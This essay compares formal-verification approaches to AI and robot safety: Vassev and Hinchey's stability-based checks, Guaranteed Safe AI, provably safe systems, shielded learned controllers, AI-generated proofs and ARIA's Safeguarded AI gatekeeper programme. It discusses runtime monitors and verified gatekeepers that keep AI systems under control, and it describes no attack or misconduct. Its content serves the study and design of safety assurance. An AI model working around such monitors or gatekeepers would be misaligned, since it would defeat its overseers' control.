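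Adaptation makes these interactions harder to foresee. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter, who developed a framework for verifying adaptive embedded systems, note that an adaptation in one module can trigger adaptations in other modules and leave the system in an inconsistent configuration. Researchers are still working on this problem. In RoboSAPIENS, a project on self-adaptive robots, the University of York leads a three-year work package that includes compositional verification, with a planned effort of 81 person-months.

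The combined guarantee also cannot be stronger than its statistical parts. If simulation shows only that each of ten components fails on at most 0.1% of trips, then up to 1% of trips may involve a failure in at least one of them, whatever engineers have proved about the rest of the car.

In an open environment, the monitors may be the most useful part. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* starts from the premise that verification against approximate models cannot give full assurance about a running robot. Its framework, Drona, monitors whether the model's assumptions still hold and, if they don't, starts a procedure to bring the robot into a safe state. Such a monitor can detect that an assumption has failed without identifying the cause. Recovery still requires a safe state within reach, and a drone over a crowd can't get to one just by stopping, as a delivery robot usually can.

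### Lyapunov stability and the eigenvalue test

Vassev and Hinchey take their idea of stability from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 work. An equilibrium is a state in which a system remains if nothing disturbs it. It is Lyapunov stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. A Lyapunov stable equilibrium is asymptotically stable if a system starting close enough to it approaches it over time.

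To test this, engineers approximate the system near the equilibrium with linear equations and find the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix, which describe how deviations grow or shrink. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, small deviations die out exponentially. If any has a positive real part, some deviations grow. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive.

For a one-variable example, let *x* be the difference between a car's speed and the speed set on its cruise control, with

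dx/dt = −0.5x

The matrix has the single entry −0.5, which is also its eigenvalue. If a slope leaves the car going 4 mph too fast, the difference shrinks to about 0.2 mph in six seconds. If the entry were +0.5, the difference would grow to about 80 mph in the same time.

The test says nothing about large deviations. If the equation is

dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.05x²

the eigenvalue at *x* = 0 is still −0.5, but a car that starts more than 10 mph too fast will speed up further. Accidents often begin with large disturbances.

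Vassev and Hinchey treat stable behaviour as deterministic and suitable for model checking, and unstable behaviour as nondeterministic. This is a mistake, because unstable behaviour can be deterministic. In the equation with +0.5, which is unstable, the same starting speed always leads to the same result. A better reason to treat the two kinds of component differently is that small modelling errors tend to die out in a stable component and grow in an unstable one, so a coarse model is safer for the stable one.

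### Distances between true and false

The 2018 paper applies these ideas to KnowLang. Vassev and Hinchey's points of stability are the states in which a goal starts and ends, the policies that support the goal, and the situations those policies handle. Behaviour is stable if it stays within the zones these points form or in "close proximity" to them. A flat tyre near a crosswalk is a point of stability simply because a policy exists for it, so "stable" here means roughly that the designers planned for the situation.

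Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge that they still have to determine the trajectory from a goal's starting state to its end state, as well as the distances ε and δ. Nobody can apply the definition until those distances are defined, because it depends on what counts as close. They also need techniques to reduce the state space by removing parts of a state's expression that are irrelevant or have little impact.

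KnowLang's states are either true or false, so they don't show how far a system is from meeting a condition. In the paper's example, a car has arrived on time if it has arrived and the journey took no longer than planned. A car that is a minute late and one that is three hours late both fail this condition. Counting the facts on which two states differ would not reliably measure how serious the difference is, because a pump that is running safely and one that is running during a leak differ by only one fact.

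With this count, every equilibrium would also meet the definition of stability, even the most dangerous. The count is always a whole number, so if δ is 0.5, the only state within δ of an equilibrium is the equilibrium itself, and a system that starts there stays there.

Engineers could get better distances from the numbers behind the states, such as speed or journey time, which KnowLang already represents as metrics. But in their 2023 chapter, Hinchey and Vassev still define a state as a true-or-false expression and list tools and a test bed for verifying KnowLang models as future work.

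Even with good distances, a stable system would not necessarily be safe. A cruise control that holds 50 mph past a school is stable because it returns the car to 50 after every slope. If a child runs into the road, the car should brake hard, which takes it far from that equilibrium. Adaptive Behavior Verification partly allows for this because it still model-checks stable components, which can catch the speeding if the engineers have included the school-zone rule. A monitor should check the speed limit directly, because one that checked only for instability would let the car pass the school at 50 mph and might even resist the emergency braking.

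## How the view compares with other proposals to base AI safety on proof

A valid proof about a machine's program can rule out mismatches between the code and its specification, but not between the specification and the world. If the specification requires the controller to stop the fuel pump during a leak, such a proof rules out a programming mistake that leaves the pump running. It doesn't help with the silent sensor failure, which is a mismatch of the second kind. Vassev expects formal methods to eliminate much of the first kind, and he doesn't promise 100% safety partly because of the second.

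Other researchers want AI safety to rest far more on proof than Vassev does. His writing on safety ends in 2017, before most of their proposals appeared, so any comparison has to be reconstructed, and similarities are not evidence of influence. The proposals differ most in what is to be verified, the model of the world it is verified against, and the strength of the promised guarantee.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

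In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in that model, and outsiders can audit this result.

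The toy pump already has all three: the list of possible steps, the formula about leaks, and the model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues add the requirement that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if feasible, by allowing for more than can really happen. Vassev and Hinchey doubted that engineers could ever know such a list was complete.

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can be a proof for all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches a correct bound as the computer runs longer. The two weaker kinds are close to the probabilistic guarantees that Vassev accepts where deduction fails. But Vassev leaves the acceptable level of risk to engineers and safety standards, while Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set it, ideally by collective deliberation.

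They cite the safety record of bridges as support. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory and measured risk but a weaker one for formal proof, since engineers achieved most of that improvement without machine-checked proofs.

### "The only path"

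In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence. They argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and a checker for one proof language takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore demand a proof from an AI they don't trust and check it themselves.

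Tegmark and Omohundro would build a requirement for proof into machines. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would not run software without one. DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. AI would discover useful algorithms, perhaps inside trained neural networks, and rewrite them as ordinary code that a proof can cover, so the deployed software would generally not be a neural network. The result would resemble Vassev's machine, which reasons with knowledge that engineers can read, except that AI would do most of the writing.

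The argument about proof checking is right, but "provably impossible" has two meanings here. A chip can reject a program with an invalid proof regardless of the AI's goals. But a proof that a drone cannot leave a field applies only to a modelled drone in modelled wind, and a strong enough gust can carry the real drone over the fence. Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and finding the proof the two really hard steps, and left the specification to people with AI assistance. In his interview, Vassev places the difficulty earlier, in capturing what the system has to do.

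### Proofs for systems that contain learned parts

Dalrymple and colleagues count Verified AI, the agenda of Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, among their central examples. Its subject, vehicles that drive partly by themselves, is closer to Vassev's. In its running example, a neural network detects obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. Nobody can write a formal definition of a pedestrian, so engineers specify that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from any object, and work out from this what the network must get right.

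No one could check the network on every possible image, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^1,800,000 forms, a number with more than 4.3 million digits.

The other drivers are hard to model too. If the model lets them do anything, a crash is always possible and verification fails. Verified AI therefore uses probabilities where engineers can estimate them and leaves the rest unrestricted. It also proposes tools to identify the assumptions a proof makes about the surroundings, so that the car can monitor those assumptions while driving. This would give Vassev and Hinchey's operational monitors specific conditions to check.

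Fulton and Platzer show how to obtain a guarantee for a learned controller without verifying what it has learned. They start with a simple model of a car approaching a fixed obstacle. At least every *T* seconds the car chooses to accelerate or brake, and a disturbance of up to *d* may push its acceleration either way. The car may accelerate only if it would still have room to brake afterwards. For a speed *v*, acceleration *A* and braking *B*, the free distance must exceed

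vT + (A + d)T²/2 + (v + (A + d)T)² / (2(B − d))

At 10 metres per second, with decisions every half second, *A* = 2, *B* = 6 and *d* = 1, this distance is about 18.6 metres. A learning algorithm can try different ways of driving, but software blocks it from accelerating when the obstacle is closer than that. The proof then covers every policy the algorithm could learn. This restriction serves the same purpose as Vassev and Hinchey's fixed range of adaptation, with a proof added.

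The proof holds as long as the equations describe the road. If ice cuts braking to 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs 25 metres just to stop, so the 18.6-metre rule is no longer safe. A second monitor compares the car's motion with the equations and can detect the mismatch, though perhaps only once the car is sliding. The algorithm then lifts its restrictions, because the model can no longer identify safe actions, and rewards the learner for returning to motion that the model predicts. In Fulton and Platzer's experiments this brought the learner back quickly, but without a guarantee. Vassev and Hinchey would have a human approve any change to the range, which would not help during a skid.

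Another algorithm keeps several models and enforces the restrictions of each one until observations rule it out. It accounts for ice only if someone thought to include an icy road among the models. In that case, the car needs about 38 metres of free road before it may accelerate, until it has evidence of better grip.

| Proposal | What engineers verify | Model of the world | Guarantee promised |
|---|---|---|---|
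| Vassev | A written specification of the system's knowledge and behaviour | Situations that engineers list, with room for learning | Deductive for simple properties, probabilistic for others, never 100% |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | An AI system together with its safeguards | Every effect relevant to safety | A proof or a bound on the risk |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Code and hardware, generally not neural networks | Formal models of physical, digital and social systems | Proof that the system cannot break its specification |
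| Verified AI | A whole system with learned parts | Part probabilistic, part open, with monitored assumptions | Strong, ideally provable |
| Fulton and Platzer | The restrictions on a learned controller | Equations of motion with bounded disturbances | Proof while the equations hold |

### The sceptics and the replies

The best-known objection to the stronger proposals is that nobody has produced the proofs about the physical world that they need. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson at length. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander, which had a guarantee for its onboard software but no proof that covered the landing on Mars, or even a short circuit in its computer. He adds that a proof about the world would need detailed data on the world's starting state, and that any guarantees would probably last only for short periods.

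Even according to the defence, every guarantee is about a model, but the model need not be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, so it doesn't need precise starting data either. This answers the demand for exactness, but someone still has to show that the temperature really stays below 50 degrees, which requires measurement and knowledge of the machine.

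*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler backup. Engineers verify only that, for the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety, and they repeat the check as the system runs. This is promising for a car on a clear road, because the backup can brake, but less helpful for a Mars lander, which cannot stop halfway down.

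Omohundro's own reply to Dickson is more ambitious. He argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems that can be verified. He also argues that the physical world can be described formally, because known physics covers everyday phenomena and each branch of engineering has its own formal models. The first point is sound, and Muehlhauser had made a similar one to Vassev in 2014. The second helps little, because nobody can compute traffic from particle physics, and engineers take many of the numbers in their simplified models from experiments under particular conditions. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough for a car to detect a child standing behind a parked van.

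In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) writes from inside the field, as the maintainer of a software testing library that about a million developers use. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but objects to exaggerated claims about it, and argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's numbers as real numbers would simplify the proof but make it irrelevant, because computer arithmetic rounds. In standard double precision, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶.

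Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a world model does not remove the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. The time this takes might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesisers are the hardest case, because proving that a sequence is harmless to people would, on this view, take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

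These objections are much weaker against Vassev than against Tegmark and Omohundro, because he never promised that a machine would be safe in all circumstances. A lander is better off with verified software than without it, whatever happens during descent. His "up to 99%" figure is easier to criticize as an overclaim. The advice to look directly for threats fits his method, which starts with an analysis of hazards.

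Hatfield-Dodds's more serious objection for Vassev is that explicit software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If a learned driver is better than one that reasons from written rules, manufacturers will choose the learned one, and nobody will build the readable "brain" that Vassev hoped to check. His argument would then apply only to the layer around the network, where Fulton and Platzer put their proof.

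### What cheaper proofs have changed

In 2014 Vassev called for more automated deduction, and AI has since supplied a great deal of it. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs without the hints that a proof tool needs, which the AI has to restore. The best model in the original study succeeded on about 68% of them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model in a later test, and *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for an AI agent.

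Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with fixed specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27, and there were ten that no agent completed. Agents failed mostly on requirements that span several parts of a program, where they tried to prove each statement separately instead of building up shared results.

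AI has also verified software that people actually use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work exposed hundreds of bugs. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Before AI agents, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years.

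The most famous case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. Once mathematicians agree that the Lean version means the same thing, nothing in the physical world, such as a sensor, a driver or a patch of ice, can make the theorem irrelevant.

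Software specifications are rarely so secure. The Claude proofs took their specifications from existing test programs, called fuzz harnesses, which feed arbitrary data to a library. Lim and colleagues built a small example to show what this approach can miss. A harness opens a stream of data, reads up to 64 bytes from it once and closes it. A proof shows that this does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. But if a stream is 64 bytes long and a user reads 40 bytes from it twice, the library reads 16 bytes past the end, so the library is faulty even though the proof is correct. Lim and colleagues conclude that the difficulty now lies in choosing what to prove rather than in proving it.

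*AxDafny* reports a similar problem with speed. Its agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. After conversion to Python, only six passed the original tests, while 44 were too slow and two ran out of memory. The conversion may account for some of the slowness. But a proof that a program gives the right answer does not guarantee that it will run fast enough, and a car whose braking software responds too late can hit someone.

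AI can help find some mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method would catch a 20 mph maximum set alongside a 40 mph minimum, but not the rule that turns off a car's engine when the brakes fail, because a program can satisfy that rule.

The most useful precedent for Vassev may be a project on the Python programming language. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from Python's main implementation into Lean. Before anyone proved anything about a copy, the agents compared it with the real function on tens of thousands of inputs. So far 4,071 functions have passed review, and the project has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Testing supports the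 model and proof covers the cases nobody tested, which is close to the division of labour that Vassev recommended. But this kind of testing requires running the real thing many times, which is quick for a Python function. A car maker cannot do the same with a child running into the road, and simulated children would run as the simulator's designers expected.

### Neural networks and the state of ARIA's programme

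Proofs that need little computation have done less for neural networks themselves. Researchers have proved how accurate some toy versions of transformers, the networks behind language models, are. But the computation needed for even the better proofs grew almost with the cube of one of the network's dimensions, so doubling that dimension would require nearly eight times as much computation.

For networks that control physical machines, a more promising method is to look for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a marble in a bowl: if it always falls, the system settles. Take the earlier cruise control with dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.05x², where *x* is the error in speed, and let V = x². Then

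dV/dt = 2x(−0.5x + 0.05x²) = −x²(1 − 0.1x)

which is negative for every error below 10 mph except zero. This one line proves that any error smaller than 10 mph in either direction dies out, whereas the eigenvalue test covered only small errors and gave no figure. If a neural network does the controlling, people may have no hope of finding such a function by hand. A second network can learn a candidate, and a small trusted program can then check it. The check still depends on the equation for the car.

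In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann presents these learned certificates as an alternative where a direct proof about a network running a power grid may be intractable. Ammann directs the largest public test of the Guaranteed Safe AI idea, the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple and, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, has £59 million in funding. It first aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

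ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed its aim and now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. In November 2025 Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme had stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI, because general models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 Ammann reported that £18 million had moved to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Funding for the resilience work is open, and the programme ends in late 2027.

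The new starting point has a good precedent. Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, led an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Muehlhauser had named her in 2014 as someone who designs for safety from the start. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration at ARIA was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall receives messages in known formats, so its designers can describe every possible input, including the hostile ones. Energy, transport and medical devices come later in Ammann's plan, where engineers will also need evidence that their models fit the physical world.
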